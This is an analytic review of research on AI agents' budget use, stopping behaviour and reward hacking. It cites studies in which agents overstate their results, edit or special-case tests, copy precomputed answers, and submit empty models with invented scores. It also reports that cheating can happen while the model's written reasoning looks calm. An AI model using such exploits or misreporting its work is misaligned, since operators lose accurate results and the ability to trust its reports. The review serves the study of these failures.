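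Epoch AI found similar habits in newer models in autumn 2026. In its October study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Neither study compared budgets, so they don't show how much the agents would have gained by continuing, but they suggest that ample resources are not enough to make an agent look beyond its first approach.

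### Searching after the answer is within reach

Some agents have the opposite problem. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) examined Search-R1, a small language model trained by trial and error to answer questions using a search engine. It could search up to four times per question. Before each search, Luo gave the question and the text found so far to a separate probe that had to answer immediately. The agent never saw the probe's answers, so they could not affect its behavior.

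Across 200 questions, the agent made 523 searches, and for 143 of them (27%) the probe could already answer correctly. On 60 questions, the extra searching only added time, since the agent's final answer was also right. On another 10, the probe was right at some point but the agent's final answer was wrong. Stopping at the right time would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%.

Some of these searches were useful to the agent, which, unlike Luo, did not have the official answers. The probe answered 18.5% of the questions correctly before any search, from the model's memory or by luck, and an agent in that position has good reason to check its guess, even if the guess turns out to be right. Search-R1 may be a satisficer with a high threshold, one that searches until it reaches more certainty than the questions require. Some search agents also continue after results they have judged useless,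 which is harder to defend as caution.

Luo then trained a second model to decide when Search-R1 had enough information. On 800 new questions, it cut searches by 3.7% and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and 27 of those stops came too soon by Luo's criterion, so deciding when to stop is evidently difficult even for a model trained only for that task.

Training can still produce an agent whose effort depends on the task rather than the cap. In *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches long records of past conversations and documents. They first trained it on a stronger model's successful runs, including that model's decisions about when it had found enough, and then rewarded the agent for finding the right sources. The agent could search for up to 20 rounds. It typically used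 three rounds on three benchmarks and six on a fourth, where answers depend on facts from several documents. Fewer than 5% of runs on each benchmark reached the limit.

This is about the clearest case of voluntary stopping in the research, but the agent did not always stop at the right time. On one benchmark, which tests memory for long conversations, the final answer was correct 65.2% of the time. Since fewer than 5% of runs exhausted the budget, in about 30% of cases the agent must have decided it had enough and the answer was still wrong. Some of these errors may have come later, when another model wrote the answer from the material the agent had collected. Yan and colleagues also found that raising the cap from 5 rounds to 20 improved results, though the gains shrank as the cap rose. An agent that typically needs only three rounds can still benefit from a high cap on its hardest questions.

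### Good enough, mistaken or stuck

Mistaken stops are the easiest to document. Some PaperBench agents claimed to have replicated a whole paper when they were far from doing so, and some models in Epoch AI's study preferred their own work to better human work. Humanity's Last Exam provides more direct evidence, because later answers added almost three times as much success when agents were told that their earlier ones were wrong. Many agents without feedback had evidently settled on wrong answers that they would otherwise have abandoned. Part of the difference may be due to elimination, since each rejection rules out a guess.

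However, agents that received feedback often seem to have stopped because they were stuck rather than satisfied with their answers. Most of their unsuccessful runs ended with the agent repeating an answer it had been told was wrong, so unless it distrusted the grader, it had run out of new answers. This happened in 99% of unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. The other unsuccessful runs used up their tokens.

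An agent that is stuck in one run may still succeed in another, as the gains from restarting on Humanity's Last Exam showed. Restarting also helped on TerminalBench, where ten shorter runs raised success from 65.7% to 72.0%. o1's long plateau in PaperBench may also have come from getting stuck, though a model of that generation could equally have reached its limit.

Contentment is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, and PostTrainBench offers the best candidates. Agents there could run the target test on their own model at any time, so they could see how low their scores were. An agent that stops after one or two training scripts, with most of its 10 hours left, has probably not run out of ideas, since other agents on the same task tried many more. It may be aiming for a model that works instead of the best model it can train. Liu and colleagues' search agents could also have done more,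 since they improved when reminded that they had tool calls left.

Other explanations remain possible even in these cases. An agent might expect no benefit from more training, or wrongly believe that it is running out of context. Some stops may be accidental, as when an agent pauses to report its progress and the scaffold treats the message as the end of the run. Qwen3 Max often stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a usable model, so satisfaction with the result doesn't explain those stops.

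Why an agent stops matters for predicting what more capable agents will do. An agent that stops by mistake would keep working if it had better judgment, as would a stuck agent if it had better ideas. Only an agent that stops when its result is good enough would still stop at the same standard, and it would probably get there sooner. The early stops in these studies are therefore weak evidence that future agents will leave large budgets unused.

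An experimenter could separate these explanations by studying agents when they stop. Replication tasks like those in PaperBench would suit this because only the experimenter can score the work. The experimenter would first ask the agent how well it had done and how much better it could do in the remaining time. A mistaken agent would overrate its work. A satisficer would rate its work accurately and acknowledge that it could be improved, while a stuck agent would expect little improvement from more time.

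Agents may explain their own behavior poorly, so the experimenter would have to check their answers against what they do. The experimenter could resume copies of each stopped run with a plain request to continue, with the true score, or with a promising method the agent had not tried. If the plain request is enough to improve the result, the agent had ideas it was not using. If it needs the true score to improve, it had misjudged its work. If only the new method helps, it was stuck. The experimenter could also vary the goal, asking some agents for a paper's main result and others for every result. A satisficer should work longer when the goal is more demanding, even if the task is otherwise the same.

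## Do agents adapt to a budget they are told about?

An agent that leaves most of its budget unused may not know how much it has left. This information is easy to provide, and providing it raised success considerably in some tests but changed nothing in others. The benefit seems to depend on how tight the budget is and whether the agent can still do something useful before running out. When small models respond to a stated limit, they mostly just stop when they reach it, whatever they have found by then.

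### Searching with a broken tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests what makes agents stop. Seven agents answered questions that each required facts from two paragraphs in a library of ten. They had eight actions per question and could use each one to search the library, look up a keyword or give a final answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. The tool failed throughout some runs but recovered after one to three failures in others, so an agent that gave up at the first bad result would lose questions it could have answered.

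After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the result was useful, and then discarded the copy, so the agent itself never saw this check. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions.

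Answering would often have been worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When the scaffold forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Left alone, it answered only one of the 284. The researchers also asked three small models to estimate their chances. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering at once as the better option at 595 points but answered at only 32 of them, so optimism about the tool is a poor explanation for not answering.

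Establishing what does make an agent stop is harder. An agent that answers more often after five bad results than after one may be responding to the results, or only to the number of steps that have passed. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step. For example, suppose an agent has just seen its fourth result in each of two runs. In the first run, it judged all four useless. In the second, it judged the second result useful and the last two useless. If the accumulation of useless results makes the agent stop, it should answer more often in runs like the first. If only the number of steps matters, it should answer equally often in both. The time-matched contrast is the difference between the two rates, pooled over decisions after three to six results.

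For the four open models, the contrast was negative, between −11 and −2 percentage points. Each further useless result made the three smallest models 1 to 2 points less likely to stop and answer, even after the researchers statistically separated this effect from that of finding something useful. For these three models, the negative contrast therefore doesn't just reflect a sensible tendency to answer after finding something useful.

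Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop searching partly on evidence that the tool was failing. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had failed from the start than when it had failed only from the third result. This comparison uses the tool's actual failures because the researchers had not saved most of Sonnet 5's judgments of the results. The finding comes from only 100 questions. In a parallel run, Sonnet 5 judged five results in a row useless on 65 of them, but without prompting it still searched to the end of its budget on 29 of those 65.

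### Doubling the deadline

The researchers had not told these agents that they were limited to eight actions. In another condition, they told the agents the limit, showed them how many actions remained, warned them that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and allowed them to answer from memory. Success rose by 2 to 14 points across the four open models. When a tool never recovered, however, the three smallest models (7 to 8 billion parameters) gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action.

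The agents might have needed all eight actions, or they might have just continued until they reached the limit. To find out which, the researchers doubled the limit to 16 and told the agents. The table covers questions on which the search tool never recovered. For the last two columns, the scaffold removed the tool after five useless results in a row, which forced the agent to answer.

| Model | Typical answering action, limit stated | Tool calls, limit stated | Correct answers, limit stated | Typical answering action, rule enforced | Tool calls, rule enforced |
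|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

The three small models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made about twice as many tool calls, and got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B depended less on the deadline and answered only one action later, but it still made 46% more calls for almost no gain. Its contrast was zero, so it seems to have timed its answers by the deadline rather than by the evidence.

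Tool use also depended on the budget when the models were not told the limit. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B went from about 8 tool calls to more than 15 when the researchers doubled the hidden cap, and they answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. They kept searching until the scaffold cut them off. Knowing the limit let them guess before the cutoff, which explains much of the improvement in success.

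When agents were forced to answer after five useless results in a row, they stopped at the same point whatever their budget, as expected of a rule that doesn't mention the budget. The same rule had surprisingly little effect as an instruction in the prompt. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it even partly. Showing the small models a running count of their useless results didn't make them stop based on that count either, even though they had been told what to do with it.

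A fixed rule can lower an agent's success rate, because the agent can't know in advance when persistence will work. When the researchers let the tool recover only after five failures, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up slightly too soon, and its success rate fell from 41% to 20%.

### A meter that nobody read

Stronger models can disregard a stated budget too. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports tests of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The agent had a counter in its prompt showing how many tokens it had used, and it received a warning that going over would fail the task.

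When Ramp told agents their budget, their success, spending and number of turns all stayed about the same. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. Grading agents partly on how few tokens they used made no difference. Ramp also gave them a tool for requesting more budget, but they never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp then made agents that reached their limit choose whether to approve more spending or stop. They approved 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. Approving carried no penalty for the agent and stopping meant abandoning the task, so an agent trying to finish should have approved. Agents still stopped about a fifth of the time under the neutral wording, which suggests they had no firm preference.

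Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, concludes that control over an agent's spending belongs outside the agent, but its results only partly support this. Ramp asked six models to act as outside controllers, each deciding from a summary of the work so far whether another agent should get more tokens. Half of the 100 tasks would succeed with more budget and half would not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The controllers were right 49% to 67% of the time. They made no mistakes when Ramp told them each task's probability of success, so the difficult part is estimating that probability. Moving the decision to another model doesn't make the estimate much easier.

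### Can agents predict what they need?

Lin and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting. They recorded complete runs by five leading models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more budget it would need or to say that success was now impossible.

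In all 20 combinations of model and task, the predicted ranges were too low more often than too high. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse, produced ranges that contained the actual usage only half the time. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of a run.

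Ramp's agents never requested more tokens, perhaps partly because they expected to finish soon. The same expectation, when wrong, could also explain some heavy token use, since it may lead an agent to keep working.

The forecasts had some value even though they came late. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" verdict would have cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered success by only 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models gave these verdicts during replays, so they could not act on them. The broken-search test suggests that they might not have stopped even if they could.

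Better budgeting would not fix every failure, however. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable programs, and many ran out. When the researchers reran those attempts without the cutoff, some improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 programs still performed clearly worse than the underlying model working directly, down from 48.

### Where seeing the budget helped

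Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit from their Budget Tracker, which adds a short note after each tool result with the number of tool uses spent and remaining and a reminder to use them well. It also gives the agent advice at the start of the run. When more than 70% of the budget remains, a search agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three promising pages. When 10% to 30% remains, it should send one focused query and open at most one page.

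With a cap of 100 uses per tool, the tracker raised three models' accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, by 1 to 2 points. With the tracker and a cap of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8%, about the same as it did with a cap of 100 and no tracker.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that extra calls help an ordinary agent until it starts stopping on its own, and that it needs prompting to use more only after that point. This is narrower than their own claim, that a bigger budget alone does not help because ordinary agents don't know they have it. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 10.3% to 12.6% as the cap went from 10 to 100. On a customer-service benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the tracker improved from 47.8% to 59.0% when the cap rose from 10 tool calls to 30, but gained nothing more at 50. With the tracker, it continued to improve, from 61.4%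 at 30 calls to 63.2% at 50.

Besides displaying the budget, the team's larger system, BATS, makes the agent keep a plan and checks each proposed answer against the question. It then decides whether to continue, change direction or start again, taking the remaining budget into account. Even after an answer passes the check, BATS keeps starting new attempts until a budget runs out. A model then picks the best answer.

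On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.6% as an ordinary agent, 14.6% with the tracker, and 18.7% with planning and checking as well. The score rose to 24.6% when the scaffold made the agent use the rest of its budget on new attempts instead of finishing, which accounted for about half of the total gain. Searches per question rose from 14 to 87, and the cost rose from about 10 cents to $1.10.

Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the software bugs Ramp had used, with the same minimal scaffold, but capped tool calls instead of tokens. With a cap of 50 calls, the tracker raised success from 36.8% to 55.4%, although agents made almost the same number of calls as without it. With a cap of 70, success rose less, from 63.0% to 70.0%.

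### Why the studies disagree

Agents told about a budget may perform differently partly because adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change how an agent performs. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a placebo in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* An open coding model repaired short, faulty Python programs and was told after each attempt how many hidden tests the new version passed. The main comparison covered 136 programs, with four runs of each in every condition.

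With no tight limit, the agent repaired 73.5% of the programs. A limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts, cut this to 53.5% when the agent wasn't told about it. Announcing the limit raised success to 57.9%, but under the same limit, replacing the announcement with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about the task being one item in a batch, raised it to 60.7%. The 2.8-point difference between the two messages could easily be chance. A countdown and several other wordings also had little effect.

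Nabi and colleagues also told the agent its limit without enforcing it, and the agent largely ignored the limit. In 22% of those runs, it continued to a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times its stated budget, compared with 25% of runs in which it was not told about a budget.

Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo prompt with irrelevant text, so some of their improvement could come from the extra text. An irrelevant sentence raised the score of Nabi's agent by 7 points, which is more than the tracker's gain on BrowseComp but much less than the 18.6 points on software. Differences between the tasks and prompts probably explain the rest of the disagreement.

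| Task | Limit | What the agent learned | What it could do near the limit | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a broken search tool | 8 actions | Actions left; no answer counts as wrong | Guess | Up 2 to 14 points |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 tool calls | Calls left, with advice for each level | Submit the fix it had | Up 18.6 points |
| Web research | 100 uses of each tool | Uses left, with advice for each level | Answer, though few runs got that far | Up 1 to 2 points |
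| Software bugs, GPT-5.4 | 50,000 tokens | Tokens left; going over fails the task | Submit the fix it had | None measurable |
| Short faulty programs | 1,532 tokens | Total tokens | Write another complete program | Down 2.8 points against the placebo |

A warning helps most when an agent would otherwise hit the limit on a run it could have rescued. On software tasks capped at 50 calls, agents without the tracker used 46 on average, and ten more calls raised their success by 16 points. Many were evidently close to a fix when the scaffold stopped them, so a reminder to finish helped. Web-research agents rarely came near their limit of 100 searches and gained little from a reminder. The agent repairing short programs had a very tight limit, but the scaffold tested each program as soon as the agent wrote it, so the agent could not save a run by submitting sooner.

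Ramp's result is the hardest to explain, because its agents could submit early and had been told that going over budget would fail the task. The choice of model may be one reason, although Ramp saw agents from several model families disregard the budget. Tokens may also be harder to manage than tool calls, because an agent can count its calls but can't easily tell how many tokens its next step will take. Ramp's prompt included no advice on what to do as the budget ran down, whereas the tracker included advice for every level of remaining budget. Ramp's budget may also have been loose enough that the warning seldom mattered, but this is difficult to check because Ramp gives no success rates at different limits.

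A fair comparison would test one model on the same bugs under the same limits, with the counter alone, the advice alone, both together and a placebo. Until someone runs it, the tracker's success is better evidence that agents can follow budgeting advice than that they can work out a budget themselves. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that small models struggled to succeed within a visible budget, and improved once training penalized exceeding it.

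### Spending to the limit without maximizing

The small models in the broken-search test look at first like maximizers, because they used all the budget they were given. Calls carried no penalty, so waiting until the last action was a reasonable policy, and a maximizer would do the same as long as the search tool might recover.

The researchers tested this by awarding 1 point for a correct answer and deducting 0.05 points for each search or lookup. In the original runs, small models that had just seen five useless results would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered immediately. Instead they continued, made about 2.5 more calls, and were right at most 7% of the time. Under the new scoring, those calls would lose them about 0.125 points, more than they could expect to earn by continuing. An agent that was maximizing its score and had a realistic view of the tool would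 have stopped. The small models still gave between 53% and 86% of their answers on the last action they were allowed.

Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 52% to 66% when its prompt included the limit and the price. It answered nearly every question before reaching the limit, even when the tool never recovered. Its score after costs rose by 15.4 points, of which 14.5 came from extra correct answers. The other 0.9 came from lower spending, equal to about one call saved for every five questions.

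Stopping at the deadline is therefore good evidence that an agent depends on an outside limit. If the operator moves the limit, the agent's behavior changes with it, and the agent doesn't restrain itself. But when an agent uses twice the resources without succeeding more often, it looks more like it is looping aimlessly than pursuing a better result. Such an agent can still be a problem, because longer runs cost more and give it more chances to do damage.

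It is unclear how far this applies to stronger agents. The researchers doubled the limit only for the four open models, and the largest of these moved its stopping point much less than the others. They did not double it for Claude Sonnet 5, which was the only agent with some tendency to stop based on the evidence and so the most likely to have kept the same stopping point.

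## Do more thinking and more attempts increase reward hacking?

In experiments so far, more thinking and more attempts both seem to increase reward hacking slightly. Harder tasks have a clearer effect, although a harder task is not the same as a larger budget. In practice, thinking, attempts and task difficulty often increase together, because an agent with more tokens can think longer before each reply, try again after a failure or take on a bigger job. Researchers usually measure the exploit rate, which is the share of runs in which they detect reward hacking.

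### More thinking before each reply

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users would not want. In one, the model is a salesperson who is $45,000 short of a quarterly target on the last day of the quarter. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and several invalid ones, such as a sale that belongs to a colleague. If the model reaches the target, the researchers count the run as reward hacking. In another setting, the model must summarize three articles, but one file is empty. The checking script tests only the format and length of each summary, so an invented one passes.

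The other settings include a customer-service agent that can withhold a rating link from angry customers, an email assistant that can hide a message recommending a rival assistant, and coding problems with one faulty test.

The researchers compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of thinking and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their developers' own low and high settings. All six had a higher exploit rate at high effort, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three models, so those increases are unconvincing individually. But if effort made no difference, all six rates would rise about once in 64 times, or somewhat more often because the models faced the same tasks.

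More thinking could plausibly raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. It gives a model more chance to reconsider an impulsive hack, but also more time to notice a flaw in the scoring and deliberately plan how to use it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some support for both effects. Every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, more thinking lowered the rate for the Claude models and raised it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

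The two Claude models also hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort, so their exploit rate was lowest with a little thinking.

Carelessness may explain part of this. In the sales setting, a model that logs every promising email as a sale will reach its target without planning to cheat, and the researchers' measure counts that as a hack. A little thinking would prevent such mistakes, but much more might lead to deliberate exploits. Checking this would require the models' full reasoning, which most of the developers hide or only summarize.

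More thinking can also make a model better at hacking without making it more likely to try. On the coding problems, a model has to pass all the correct tests as well as the faulty one, so a model that can't solve the problem can't complete the hack either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to limit this effect by making many of the exploits easy, but they still found that some models without reasoning training made too little progress in the more complicated settings to hack.

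Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards high-scoring answers, had a larger effect than effort did. The researchers compared four open models before and after this training, and the exploit rate rose by 32% to 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training involved code. How often models hack when given time to think may therefore depend heavily on what their training rewarded.

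These results provide little evidence about long runs. The multiple-choice settings allow a single reply, the coding problems allow three submissions, and the customer-service agent can send at most ten messages. Only the setting with the missing article, which allows up to 60 turns, comes close to the runs that a larger budget would extend. The models also date from 2025, so effort could affect models from late 2026 differently.

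### More attempts at an impossible task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of extra attempts on tasks that no honest agent could complete. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. For example, if the description requires a function to return 2 for some input, a changed test might require 3. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. An agent that passes every test must therefore have broken its instructions.

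Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special code for the exact inputs in the tests, or counted how often a test called a function so that the function could return a different answer the second time. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, which let it pass two contradictory tests.

The main comparison covered 349 real software bugs, each with contradictory tests that made the task impossible to pass without cheating. Averaged over the models, agents cheated on 33% of these tasks when allowed one submission, and on 38% when allowed up to ten and told after each which tests had failed. On the original, solvable versions, the extra submissions raised success from 80% to 83%.

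If every submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, two submissions would give

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 55%,

and ten would give 98%. The actual figure of 38% is far lower. Of the 67% of runs that would not have produced a cheat with one submission, only about one in 13 produced one when the agent had up to nine more. If agents used all nine, that is a chance of less than 1% per extra submission.

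Differences between models and tasks probably explain much of this. An average of 33% can combine cases where a model almost always cheats with cases where it almost never does, and repeated attempts change little in either. Zhao's warning about mixtures of tasks also applies here.

Agents could also see the tests fail many times before their first submission, because they had a command line and the exact command that would run the tests. Each run was capped at 50 turns regardless of how many submissions were allowed. The experiment therefore varied how many times an agent could submit its work but not how long it could work, and raising the budget itself could have a larger effect.

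Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that these agents pursue the score by any available means. Such an agent would have cheated on almost every one of these tasks, since nothing else could raise its score and editing a test takes little skill. Yet 62% of runs ended without a successful cheat. In some of those runs, the agent may have tried to cheat and failed, because most exploits still require it to pass the remaining tests honestly, but inability probably doesn't explain all of them.

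The value of extra submissions depends on the share of tasks that are impossible. They raised the honest success rate on solvable tasks by 3 points and the cheating rate on impossible tasks by 5 points, so they add more honest solutions than cheats if fewer than three in eight of an operator's tasks are impossible. An operator might still decide against them, since a cheat that looks like a working fix can do more harm than an honest failure.

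Starting several fresh runs and keeping one that passes could be much riskier. On an impossible task, only a cheating run can pass, so this method always selects a cheat if there is one. With ten runs, the chance of accepting a cheat would be 98% if each run independently had a 33% chance of cheating, but 33% if each model either always or never cheated on a given task. The true figure is probably between the two.

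### A permitted way to give up

Zhong and colleagues also found that some agents cheat far less when they can give up. In the standard set-up, an agent that failed the tests had to continue, even though its instructions told it to stop if the tests were flawed. When agents could end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Success on the solvable tasks declined only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

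Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. When models could abandon or skip an impossible task, exploit rates fell greatly for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others. This option worked best in the setting with the missing article, where rates fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

About five-sixths of GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tests therefore depended on having no permitted way to stop. The wording of the prompt also affected how often it cheated. On a set of shorter coding problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the real software bugs, the stricter wording had less effect, lowering the rate from 66% to 54%. Both differences are larger than the 5 points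 that extra submissions added on average.

This matters for any experiment, such as McFadyen and colleagues', that raises a budget using a scaffold that keeps prompting the agent to try again. On a task the agent cannot solve, such a scaffold gives it more time but no acceptable way to finish. The scaffold would then account for part of any rise in cheating, and the experimenter could measure that part by repeating the test with an option to give up.

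Restricting access was more effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, and Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell sharply when Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only. Making the files read-only works less well against agents that use other exploits, such as writing special code for the tests' inputs.

### Longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks that can be solved honestly but also have shortcuts: processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Software records every command and file access and flags exploits. In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls without a shortcut. It instead copied precomputed answers from a file it found in a neighboring folder and finished in two calls.

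Across 13 models, the overall exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Thaman also reduced the opportunities for exploits by removing files like the one o3 had found, protecting the scoring software and checking each step more strictly. This cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed success on the tasks.

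Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, to study the effect of task length. Agents rarely cheated in chains of one or two steps. The rate of cheating rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly. A constant chance of cheating at each step would have produced a steady rise with no jump.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth step. In the first four, agents can check their own work, for instance by counting rows or testing a file's format. The fifth is the first step graded against data or conditions the agent cannot see. In the data-processing tasks, for example, the agent must report how well a trained model performs on hidden data. An agent that cannot tell whether its honest answer is correct has less reason to do the work properly.

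If that is correct, the important change is the loss of feedback, not the number of steps. Moving the hidden check to the second step would test this, since the jump should move with it. Comparing the fifth step at the end of a chain with the same step as a separate task would be another test. Length may still have some effect of its own, because Thaman found a similar but weaker trend in chains of much simpler tasks that don't follow the same plan.

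The evidence for the jump is also thin. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 chains at each length. The average exploit rate for five-step chains was 8.1%, or about five chains. With so few cases, chance could have produced part of the jump or the leveling off that followed.

Longer chains may also have left agents short of time. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and if that limit covered a whole chain, agents had less time per step as the chains grew. At least one agent cited time as its reason for cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model, but it read the checking script and saw that the script never opened the model file. It submitted an empty file with invented scores, reasoning that it should prioritize a valid submission given the time constraints.

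### Harder tasks

Thaman also gave agents harder versions of the tasks. These had the same opportunities to cheat, but two to ten times as much data and more misleading files and hidden checks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including the two Claude models that had not cheated on the standard versions.

The extra steps alone would produce some increase. The last column below shows the estimated rate on hard tasks if the chance of cheating at each tool call had stayed the same.

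| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models that already cheated often, the extra calls are enough to explain the increase. There is no sign that these models became more likely to cheat at any given step. The estimate is rough because 12 and 23 calls are medians for successful honest solutions, and individual models will have used different numbers of calls.

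Among the models that rarely cheated on standard tasks, cheating rose by more than expected from the extra calls alone. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while the honest solution remains manageable. The evidence for each Claude model on its own is weak. With so few runs, its true rate on standard tasks could have been about 1% even though no run contained an exploit, and a 1% rate would be enough to explain its results on the hard tasks. But all six models with observed rates below 1% on standard tasks exceeded the prediction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

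None of this shows the effect of a larger budget. The tasks became longer and harder, and the hard versions also had tighter limits on time and memory, so agents had smaller budgets relative to the work.

According to Thaman, agents cheat when a shortcut is much easier than honest work. If so, raising the budget for a task could reduce cheating if the agent can solve the task honestly but found it difficult within the old budget. On an impossible task, a larger budget would only give the agent more opportunities to cheat. Running the same hard tasks at several budgets would test this.

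By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Honest work could never succeed on these tasks, so greater difficulty could only make cheating harder, because an agent still had to understand the code and pass the other tests. In Thaman's tasks, the honest work became harder while the shortcuts stayed the same. Both results are consistent with agents responding to the difference in effort between honest work and cheating.

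### Does repeated failure lead to cheating?

Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra submissions raise cheating because agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. An older collection of cases, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, notes that many hacks follow failed attempts but leaves open how common this is. In one example, OpenAI's o1-preview tried several times to speed up a script that trains a model, failed, and then replaced the training with a copy of the original model plus random noise. But in another, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation and immediately decided to copy the reference answer.

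Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides evidence of a possible mechanism in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back through it and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then measure how active a pattern such as "desperate" was while the model worked on something else. The emotion names are only labels for these patterns, and Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

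In one test, Claude had to write a function that could sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only because the numbers in the tests had a special property, and it subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

To test whether the pattern influenced cheating or merely accompanied it, the researchers artificially changed its strength on a set of similar tasks. Strengthening "desperate" increased reward hacking, while strengthening "calm" reduced it, which is good evidence that these patterns influence cheating. With "desperate" strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical, so a person reading it might have noticed nothing unusual.

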